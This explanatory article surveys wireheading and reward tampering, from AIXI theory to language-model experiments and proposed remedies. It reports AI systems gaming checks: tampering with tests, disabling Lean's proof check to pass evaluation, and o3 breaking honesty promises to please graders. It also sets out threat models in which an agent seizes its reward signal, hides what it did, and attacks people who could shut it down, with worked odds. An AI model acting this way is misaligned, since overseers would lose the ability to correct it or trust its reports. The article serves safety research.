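A test by Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, comes closer to the delusion box. They converted simple grid games, designed in 2017 to test the safety of AI agents, into text so that language models could play them. In one game, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and one square makes every tomato look watered while the agent stands on it. A hidden score records how many tomatoes are actually watered.

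| Model | Reward it observed | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao say the large gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with the models exploiting the observations. But the prompts did not explain the aim of the game or how it gave rewards, so a model could have stepped on the square without understanding the square's effect. The highest possible observed reward was about 55, so even GPT-5-mini was far from exploiting the square fully. In another game, a Qwen model earned a high safety score by accident, because it mistook the square that shut it down for an item to collect.

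None of these tests showed a large model abandoning its task to keep its reward at the maximum. The models in Thaman's benchmark tampered with a check, submitted the result and finished, and they received no reward during the test. Their behaviour looks more like a habit from training than the behaviour of Ring and Orseau's agent, which would keep using the box for as long as it could.

Reward hacking can still lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. According to Thaman's summary of a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a model that learned to hack its rewards in realistic coding tasks could go on to deceive and to sabotage work in other situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found some of the same effect outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

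### Valuing the world instead of the signal

Hibbard's proposed remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. For example, Hibbard says that when his dogs are out of sight, he still cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from what he believes about them. Covering his eyes would not make them happier, and would make it harder to look after them.

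An agent with a model-based utility function learns a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the things in that model. In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a switch that the agent can observe directly. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then resets at random, and the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and will be right half the time on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. False observations could make its predictions appear perfect, but its utility depends on the switch, so it doesn't alter its observations.

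Hibbard worked this out for two examples but did not prove it for agents in general. In both examples, the agent has to keep observing the environment because the environment is partly random. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with a perfect model could do its job without observing anything, so it would have no reason to avoid the delusion box and nothing to gain from using it.

The harder problem is to connect the utility function to a model that the agent has not yet learned. The designers might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", but the agent has to find something in its model that matches John Smith and his health. It has no usable goal if it finds no match, and it pursues the wrong goal if it picks the wrong one. The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard's page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person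 who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

These difficulties are worse for neural networks, because designers cannot easily interpret their internal models. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function based on an agent's beliefs has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets.

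### Judging changes by the present goal

Suppose the office robot can rewrite its reward function to give 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. If it adds up the rewards it will receive, rewriting is worth 1,000 and delivering is worth 17, so it rewrites. If it judges every future by its present function, which gives one point per parcel, rewriting is worth 0 because nobody will deliver the parcels. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this second rule for agents that can change their own code. Hibbard proved that an agent following a version of it never replaces its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement, it discounts the future at a constant rate, and its environment cannot read or alter its program.

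That proof applies to any utility function, including one that values only the reward signal. An agent with that function would keep it and go on using the delusion box. An agent that judges possible futures by its present function therefore has a reason to preserve the function, but it can still manipulate the inputs. For example, a robot whose present function counts scans will still give a high score to a future in which it scans the same label all day.

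The rule can also make an agent protect a mistake in its reward function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid game in which the designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards it for rocks. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward-seeking agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

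One way around this is for the agent to plan as if its present reward function would always guide its actions, even though a correction may change that function. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out, so it accepts the correction if it comes and ends up gathering diamonds. However, it also won't protect its reward function from accidents. The approach works only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, for example, the agent might want to change it to persuade them to cooperate.

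### Treating reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to keep the convenience of rewards without making reward the agent's goal. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about a true utility function that it does not know. This alone does not prevent wireheading, because an agent can tamper with evidence too.

They show this with a chess-playing agent that is unsure whether it should win or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values losing at 1. Both value a neutral result at 0. The agent can choose the evidence that makes its goal easiest to reach by losing on purpose and setting its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and values this plan at 1.

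The remedy is to restrict the actions the agent may consider. For every result an action might lead to, the agent compares the probability that its sensor will report each reward with the probability of that reward given its present beliefs about the true utility function. It may take the action only if the two probabilities always agree. If it lost and rigged the sensor, it would expect a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the plan is forbidden.

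Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent restricted in this way cannot expect its actions to shift its beliefs about utility in its favor. It can still learn from rewards, but before acting it must value each result by its current beliefs. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than a neutral result, so the agent tries not to lose. In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which its sensor was accurate.

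Everitt and Hutter's proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the agent's two predictions agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor, and someone has to ensure that they do. In the simulation, the agent could work out suitable beliefs about ten possible utility functions from two states that the designers knew to be free of tampering. Everitt and Hutter did not settle how to do this for much larger sets of functions, or whether approximate agreement would be enough. Their theorem removes the agent's incentive to wirehead, but the agent could still wirehead by accident, or someone else could wirehead it.

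Everitt and colleagues warn that making an agent seek information about its user's preferences might give it an incentive to interrogate the user by force.

### Keeping the agent away from its evaluator

Developers of language models mostly rely on a simpler remedy, putting the evaluation out of the model's reach. In the self-grading experiment, this meant ignoring the model's grade when setting its reward. Africa and Ting caution that this might not be enough, because a model that understands its situation could still inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it.

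Thaman tested several technically simple protections together, including stricter checks, protected evaluation files and less access to other files. They cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely fell, from 83.2% to 82.8%. However, these exploit rates include only the exploits that the benchmark could detect, and Thaman expects better models to find subtler ones.

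An agent can also get unearned reward from an evaluator it cannot modify. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The evaluator was isolated from the agent and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the agent had put an instruction in its proof file that switched off Lean's central check, followed by a false proof. The evaluator built the file and gave the agent the full reward. Isolation protected the evaluator's code, but the evaluator still had to process a file the agent had written.

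Developers can also monitor the model during training and penalise any tampering. In experiments from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalties stopped the hacks that a monitor detected, but the models still learned the ones it missed. The paper proposes adding two sets of neurons to the model, training it so that the unwanted behaviour collects in one set, and then removing that set. This makes better use of a weak monitor, because training does not push the model towards the hacks that the monitor misses.

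Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to hold indefinitely against more capable agents, and prefer designs in which the agent has nothing to gain from tampering. They argue that, under reasonable assumptions, designers could remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs and having the agent ignore future changes to its reward function when it plans. This would not change the behavior of the robot that leaves the heavy boxes behind, because that robot never tampered with anything.

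## Whether a wireheading AI would be harmless

An agent that keeps its own reward at the maximum does no useful work, but it may also do no harm. The best-known version of this idea is a joking 2018 tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who wrote that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task harder than hacking its reward function. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* explains that the joke was aimed at Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how much work that was and idle instead, like the Dude in the film *The Big Lebowski*. Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a clever machine first considers whether it would be easier to do a task or to get out of it.

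Bach's "theorem" has no proof, and the tweet does not mention safety. As an argument that we have little to fear from such an AI, it would run roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent AI wants a high reward signal, and values its task only as a way to get one.
2. Hacking the signal is easier than doing the task.
3. The AI takes the easiest route to what it wants.
4. Once it controls the signal, it has nothing left to do.
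5. It therefore becomes idle, and an idle AI is safe.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

AIXI is defined to maximize reward, but training with rewards may not produce an agent like AIXI. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is usually "not the optimization target" of the agents it trains. On this view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If the office robot gets reward for bringing parcels to the mail room, training strengthens its habits of spotting parcels and carrying them there. Suppose the robot later learns that it could reward itself by pressing a button. Pressing it would deliver no parcels, and the resulting training would shift the robot's goal from delivering parcels to pressing the button. A robot that aims to deliver parcels therefore has a reason not to press it. Turner compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on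 their genes without making that their main aim.

The online question *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions a reply from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner's essay mainly concerned algorithms that adjust an agent's habits after each reward. Other programs search through possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward, and there is no obvious reason their search would miss the button.

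Some tasks also seem to require an interest in reward. An agent that has fifty attempts to master an unfamiliar video game must guess what raises the score, test its guesses and act on the results. That amounts to pursuing reward, whatever the deeper motive. But the agent would not necessarily do the same in the mail room, where it already has a goal that works.

Language models complicate Turner's argument because they learn about reward from text before they are trained with it. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in that training and grow stronger. Turner has accepted this point, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

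In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how far language models follow whatever grades them. They trained copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers, then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither version had received safety training.

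This is good evidence that training made o3 more responsive to its grader, at least on tasks like these. It is weaker evidence for premise 1, because the test cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model of the second kind has no reason to keep pleasing graders who no longer have power over it. Such a model would then pursue its other goal rather than stop at a high score.

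If Turner is right, Bach's argument fails at the start, but this isn't reassuring, because an AI that wants parcels, or something loosely related to parcels, has no wish to sit idle. Designers also can't count on intelligence to rule out wireheading. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2013) called wireheading an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain capacity, despite a common opinion that such machines would choose to avoid it.

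### Is hacking the easy option?

Almost any way of hacking a reward signal is easier than turning the Earth into paperclips. But most tasks are much smaller, and summarising a report is probably easier than breaking into the computer that grades the summary. Designers can also make hacking harder by keeping the reward signal out of the agent's reach, although an agent that still pursues the signal may then need power over the people who guard it.

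Ease matters only to an agent whose objective penalises effort. Any other maximiser compares plans by the reward they bring, so it prefers a difficult plan that secures its reward for a thousand years to an easy one that secures it for a week. If the hack takes only a moment, the agent may also be able to do both the hack and its work.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied small agents in a grid world where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward by relieving three artificial needs, and some had an action that reset all three to zero. Each need started at 0.5, and the reward for relief was capped at the sum of the squares of these starting values, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so an agent that never solved the task could earn at most 0.75 per episode. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its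 needs once or twice and also solving the task.

The trained agents did not learn to do both. When the reset action was available, they solved the task in 2 of 80 runs and their choices stayed close to random. Without it, they solved the task in 71 of 80 runs. They neglected the task because they learned badly, so their behavior only superficially matches Bach's prediction. A superintelligent AI would be very unlikely to overlook a plan worth nearly twice as much.

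### What is left to do after the hack

An AI that wants only reward, and has an easy way to get it, still has to guard against losing it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward signal and have reason to defend it.

The argument starts with how an agent learns what its reward stands for. Each time the office robot delivers a parcel, its count goes up. The reward could be for parcels or for the number that the scanner sends, and every delivery fits both explanations. No observation can refute the explanation that the reward is for the number, because the scanner sends a number whenever the robot receives a reward. But the robot can easily test whether the reward is for parcels by scanning an old label. If the count goes up, the robot learns that it can get the reward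 without delivering parcels.

The robot now controls its signal, but people may repair the scanner or switch the robot off. If it wants high reward for as long as possible, it has a reason to stop them, by hiding what it has done or removing anyone who could interfere. It can then guard against rarer dangers, such as power cuts, and each extra safeguard takes energy. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

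Reducing the risk of losing its signal can be worth a lot to the robot. Suppose it has seized the signal and receives a reward of 1 per day, but at the end of each day there is a 1% chance that somebody cuts the signal off for good. It then expects 1/0.01 = 100 days of reward. If it attacks the people who might cut the signal and succeeds, the daily risk falls to 0.1% and it expects 1,000 days. If the attack fails, it gets nothing more. The attack is worth trying if its chance of success is above 100/1,000, or 10%.

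The result depends heavily on how much weight the robot gives to future rewards. If it discounts rewards by a factor γ per day and faces a daily risk *q*, its expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ(1 − *q*)).

| How the robot values the future | Value at 1% daily risk | Value at 0.1% daily risk | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 55% |
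| γ = 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 93% |
| Only the next ten days count | 9.6 | 10.0 | 96% |
| Only today counts | 1 | 1 | An attack never helps |

If the robot did not discount future reward, it would also give up all reward for as long as 229 days of preparation, while still facing the usual 1% risk per day, to bring the daily risk down to 0.1% afterwards. It would then have reason to continue, because cutting the risk to 0.01% would again multiply its expected reward by ten. The agent that kept recounting its paperclips gained less from each recount, since its doubts concerned a single success. The robot faces the danger anew every day, so its gains do not shrink in this way unless its lifetime is limited or it discounts the future.

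Editing its own estimate of the risk to zero would be far easier for the robot than fighting anyone, but it wouldn't make people any less likely to switch the robot off. The robot can see this if it judges the edit by its present estimate.

The example leaves out peaceful ways to reduce the risk. If the robot could lower the risk to 0.2% a day by delivering enough parcels to keep everyone happy, it would expect 500 days of reward without attacking, and an attack would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 50%. This supports Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy an AI's preferences when doing so takes few resources.

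Critics can reject several steps in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument. Turner denies that trained agents will mainly want reward. An agent might also start out so inclined to believe that parcels matter that it never seriously considers the alternative. This seems plausible for a program that has only seen a chessboard, but less so for one that knows about computers and scanners. Even a suspicious agent may find no easy way to test its suspicion, or may plan over too short a period for the test to be worthwhile. Finally, the agent can cause a catastrophe only if it can overcome its owners' efforts to stop it. If a robot seizes its reward signal but is no cleverer than its owners, they will probably have it back in the workshop within days.

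### Short horizons and a sealed room

The robot in the table's last row has no reason to defend a signal beyond today. Designers could aim for this by dividing an agent's life into short episodes and having it maximise only the current episode's reward. But an agent connected to the internet might do a lot of damage within an hour. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) therefore combines short episodes with confinement in a theoretical design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

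BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends at once, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Anything BoMAI does can therefore affect the outside world only after its rewards for the episode are settled, so taking over a power station, for example, would not earn it anything.

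The design is also meant to be useful. In some episodes a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from the mentor. The paper proves that if BoMAI's initial hypotheses include the true one, it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while needing the mentor less and less.

There is a loophole, however, because as long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory, everything BoMAI has seen fits two hypotheses: its reward is the number the operator gives, or it is the number stored in memory. If BoMAI acts on the stored-number hypothesis, it could try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the memory.

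Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. BoMAI can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens if the operator's number is what counts, but it must also track outside events if tampering could count. Each extra memory cell multiplies a hypothesis's starting weight by a factor β, which is less than 1. With β at 0.1, six extra cells make the weight a million times smaller. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, so does the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to hypotheses that give it a reason to influence the outside world.

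The proof assumes that every accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true hypothesis does. The evidence for this is indirect. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those working in larger environments used more memory. The guarantee also covers only BoMAI's eventual behaviour, though Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn quite early that an open door means no more reward. No real computer could run the design, which they offer as a theoretical starting point.

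BoMAI might still misbehave inside the room. It benefits from giving answers that convince the operator, even if they are wrong, and it could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. If BoMAI found a way to set its own reward, it would have no use for power beyond the room and would probably keep the reward at its maximum until the time limit. This is close to the harmless idler Bach imagined, but it depends on the locked room and the short time horizon.

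Some language models may turn out to care only about the near term, even without being confined to a sealed room. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that an AI that cares only about the reward for its current action may be less likely to take over than one that cares about reward over a whole episode, and just as useful in ordinary work. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes AIs that want to do well in training and tests as "notably safer" in many ways than classic schemers, which hide their aims from people while working against them. It still identifies ways the safer AIs could disempower humanity.

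### Would it be safer to leave the weakness in place?

If wireheading were a mild failure, moderate progress in AI safety could be worse than very little, because it might prevent wireheading without fixing more dangerous faults. An AI that finds a way to hack its reward halfway through training has little reason to become more intelligent. If safety researchers made AIs uninterested in tampering with their reward, an AI might become far more capable before anything went wrong, and its remaining faults could then be more dangerous than an addiction to its own reward.

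Wireheading works as a safety valve only for AIs that are too weak or short-sighted to defend their reward signal. A superintelligent AI that hacked its reward might protect it in the ways described above. If a weaker AI becomes idle, its developers will still want a working product, so they will look for a fix or train another model, whether or not safety researchers help. The fix may be easy. When Metoyer penalized the agents 0.1 for each use of the reset action, they went back to solving the task in every run. The argument gives safety researchers little reason to hold back from helping with a fix, but it is a good reason not to treat an AI as safe just because it has stopped tampering.

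Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed a middle option of channeling reward hacking into a "spillway" motivation so that alignment fails more safely.

Some people have also used Bach's idea to explain why we see no alien civilisations. Perhaps every civilisation that could cross the galaxy, or the AI that replaced it, discovers how to satisfy itself directly and stays at home. This explanation works only if nearly all of them do so, because a few exceptions could spread across many stars. Even wireheaders might leave home to make their satisfaction last, since other stars would offer them energy and a refuge when their own sun died.

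## When ending its own existence is an agent's best move

An agent that has seized its reward signal may fight anyone who could switch it off, because it expects positive rewards for as long as it runs and none afterwards. If all its rewards were negative, getting none would be the best result available, so the agent's best move would be to switch itself off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves both claims for idealised agents similar to AIXI.

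### Death as missing probability

Martin and colleagues say an agent dies when it stops receiving observations and rewards. AIXI needs a new observation before it can choose its next action, so if none arrives, it never acts again.

AIXI can take its death into account without a concept of death. Some of the programs it uses to predict the world get stuck and never print another observation. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, the probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call a probability model with such a shortfall a semimeasure.

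Suppose the office robot is about to carry a parcel down the stairs. Its model gives a 60% chance that it will next observe a successful scan, with a reward of 1, and a 30% chance that it will find the mail room closed, with a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10% as the chance that the robot dies on the stairs. If μ(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the probability of observation *e* after history *h* and action *a*, the probability of death is

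*L*(*h*, *a*) = 1 − Σ μ(*e* | *h*, *a*),

where the sum covers every possible observation, including its reward.

Martin and colleagues also model death as a permanent state in which the agent gets the same observation and reward forever, whatever it does. They proved that this is equivalent to missing probability if that reward is 0. They add a "death" observation to the model, give it the missing 10%, and make it repeat forever with a reward of 0. The robot's expected reward on the next step was 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6, and the new observation adds 0.1 × 0 = 0. It also adds 0 at every later step, so every plan keeps its value. The robot therefore acts as if death were worth exactly 0, even though nobody programmed that value into it.

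### Why the sign of the rewards matters

The two main theorems concern an agent that knows how its environment works. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the agent always has at least one action whose value is not 0. If an action *a*′ is certain to kill the agent, then *L*(*h*, *a*′) = 1. The agent receives no further reward, positive or negative, so the action's value *V*(*h*, *a*′) is 0.

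- **If no reward is negative, the agent avoids certain death.** Some other action *a* has a value that is not 0, and that value must be positive. So *V*(*h*, *a*) > 0 = *V*(*h*, *a*′).
- **If every reward is negative, the agent seeks certain death whenever it is available.** Any action *a* that might let it survive leads to at least some chance of a negative reward. So *V*(*h*, *a*) < 0 = *V*(*h*, *a*′).

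For example, an agent that can live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.2 per step expects a total of 2, ignoring any discount. Death is worth 0, so it prefers to live. If its designers subtract 1 from each reward, it gets −0.8 per step and expects −8, so it prefers to die.

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices. If every plan lasts ten steps, subtracting 1 per step lowers every total by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But an agent that dies at once has no steps to subtract from, so the value of death stays at 0, and the agent prefers death if the subtraction makes the total for every other plan negative. If the designers model death as a permanent state and subtract 1 from its reward too, the agent goes back to preferring life.

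| Rewards | Living for ten steps | Dying now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per step alive, 0 after death | 2 | 0 | Live |
| 1 subtracted while alive | −8 | 0 | Die |
| 1 subtracted from every step, alive or dead | −8 | −10 | Live |

Hutter earlier guessed that AIXI might kill itself, but only if it had learned to expect maximal reward after death. Here, expecting no reward after death is enough to make ending its existence the agent's best move.

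The theorems do not cover agents that get both positive and negative rewards, but the same comparison applies. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 2 on each of the next five steps and −1 on each of the five after that. It would get 5 in total if it lived through all ten steps and 10 if it died after the fifth, so its best plan is to die after the fifth step.

An agent with only positive rewards may still risk its life. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, while a dangerous one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it gets the reward. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the dangerous action gave a reward of 4, always choosing it would be worth 4/3,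 and the agent would risk its life at every step.

Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying, and suggest that it could instead represent ignorance about what happens next. An agent that assumes the worst when it is ignorant would treat the missing probability as a future with the lowest possible rewards. If the lowest reward is 0, this gives the same values as death. But if rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst future over ten steps is worth −10, while death is worth 0, so the agent would prefer staying alive for a total reward of −8. The theorem about seeking death therefore depends on how one interprets AIXI's probabilities.

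Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, describe the same behaviour without AIXI's unusual probabilities, in an ordinary model with states, actions and a shutdown state that the agent cannot leave. If shutdown gives a reward of 0 and everything else gives less, the best plan is to shut down as soon as possible. Gunter and colleagues consider such an agent fairly safe but not very useful. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using the effect as a safety device.

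### An agent that has to learn whether it can die

AIXI does not know its environment in advance, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Each time it survives a danger, it becomes more confident that it was never at risk of dying.

Suppose the office robot thinks the stairs are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, where dangerous means that each trip has a 10% chance of killing it. It therefore estimates the risk of its first trip at 5%. In fact, the stairs are dangerous. Each trip it survives multiplies its odds that they are dangerous by 0.9, because it would have only a 90% chance of surviving a trip on dangerous stairs. After 10 trips it thinks there is a 26% chance that the stairs are dangerous, and estimates the risk of the next trip at 2.6%. After 50 trips its estimate is about 0.05%, but the true risk is still 10%.

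Only about 1 robot in 200 would survive that long. Someone watching all 200 could learn from the deaths that the stairs were dangerous, but no robot can learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that in any computable environment, even a dangerous one, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying approaches zero in the long run.

This applies only to the actions that AIXI takes. In another example, one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps learns nothing about jumping, so it may keep believing that a jump would kill it. Such a belief could stop an agent from ever trying a harmless action. AIXI can therefore become certain that it will go on living without concluding that it is immortal.

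The theorem about seeking death does not cover agents that are still learning. An agent with negative rewards would probably try actions it believed to be deadly, and each time it survived one, it would consider that action less likely to kill it. Martin and colleagues also caution that agents people can actually build may behave differently.

### Agents that ended the game early

Agents trained in simulated environments usually get no reward after an episode ends. Their designers may never have chosen this value of 0, but it can affect what the agents learn much as the value of death affects AIXI.

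ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a game in which a simulated wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a boulder, and lost 0.1 for every second it took. In early training, the wolf learned to run into the boulder, which ended its life and stopped the time penalty. The game went viral in China in 2021, and many people saw their own burnout in the wolf.

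Suicide was a good choice only for a wolf that could hardly catch anything. Suppose the wolf loses 2 points during a 20-second chase. Ignoring the time it takes to reach the boulder, chasing is better than crashing if the chance of catching a sheep is above 10%, because at 10% the expected score is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, the same as for a crash. One of the game's designers blamed the suicides on too little training, and with more training the wolf did learn to catch sheep.

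Researchers had already met the problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In one common method, a second program called a discriminator estimates the probability *D* that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when *D* is higher. If the reward is log *D*, it is never positive, and the agent can avoid further losses by ending the episode. Another formula, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), can give positive or negative rewards, but most are negative early in training because the discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from the expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reported that agents commonly ended episodes early as a result, instead of learning to imitate the expert.

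Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, called this "termination bias". In one of their tests, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. When every step carried the same penalty and the agent received no guidance from the expert, it went to the nearest door. That was the red one in 25% of cases by one measurement and 38% by another.

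An agent may also end an episode to gain reward. In the game Road Runner, agents learned to die at a precise moment on the first level to replay part of it. *Trial without Error* (2017) explains that they earned more points there than on the second level, which took a long time to master. The agents kept earning rewards after dying, so making every reward positive would not have stopped them.

### Agents that kept the game from ending

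If every step brings a positive reward, finishing a task can cost an agent all its future rewards. Jena and colleagues analysed an agent that copies an expert up to the last step and then has two options. It can finish and get one more reward, *R*, or it can alternate between wrong and right moves and get *R* every other step. With a discount factor γ, the second option is worth

*R*(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + ...) = *R*γ/(1 − γ²).

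This is more than *R* whenever γ is above about 0.618. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, going in circles is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar case from a 2018 study of the game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ended the game. A learned reward function gave it credit for reaching the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely.

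Other systems have frozen a game to avoid losing. In 2013, a program played Nintendo games by trying to increase certain numbers in the console's memory. In Tetris, it paused just before it would have lost and left the game paused. In Bubble Bobble, it paused when it was in trouble, waited until its search found a way out, and then played on. So a pause may be part of a plan to continue.

### Setting penalties and endings

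Designers can find many of these problems before training by adding up the reward for each way an episode could end. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, comparing a trip that ended in a crash halfway with a car that stayed safely parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

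The totals also show how much crash risk a reward function allows. Suppose a successful 10 km trip is worth 1, staying parked is worth 0, and a crash is worth −100. Driving is better than staying parked if the car completes more than 100 trips per crash, which is about 1,000 km. Knox and colleagues found that none of the nine functions required safer driving than they roughly estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine came from a racing game.

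A larger crash penalty can create the opposite problem. A car that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive, and then never get enough practice to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a more competent driver, or with a small crash penalty that gradually rises to its proper level. Designers should therefore check the reward totals for a half-trained agent as well as a perfect one. The wolf's rewards favoured hunting only if the wolf already hunted well.

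Designers also need to decide what an agent gets after an episode ends. If the wolf's designers had kept deducting points for the rest of the 20 seconds after a crash, the wolf would have lost 3 points by hitting the boulder and only 2 in an unsuccessful chase. Designers can test for this kind of problem simply by adding the same number to every per-step reward. If this changes which ending scores best, the episode's length is influencing the agent's choice.

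Kostrikov and colleagues had their system learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, based on what the expert did. This works less well when success and failure both lead to the same final state. Jena and colleagues compared four approaches on tasks where a wrong move could end the episode, with 60 test runs for each result.

| Reward during the episode | Open the red door out of four | Open the red door, then the blue one | Reach the goal without touching lava |
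|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned reward for the final state | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The third row comes from Jena and colleagues' own version of Kostrikov's method, which used a different training algorithm, so it may understate how well the original would do. The best results came from log *D* − log(1 − *D*). Kostrikov and colleagues had linked this formula to early endings in tasks where the agent was supposed to keep going, whereas Jena's tasks rewarded finishing quickly. A formula that can give both positive and negative rewards can therefore still make stopping the better choice if most of its early rewards are negative.

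Other researchers can check for these problems only if they know when an episode ends and what reward the agent gets at each step. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and time-step length.

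## Giving an AI the goal of being shut down

The simulated wolf ran into a boulder because its designers had accidentally given it a reason to end the simulation early. Goldstein and Robinson propose deliberately building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. It would do useful work only as a means to that end.

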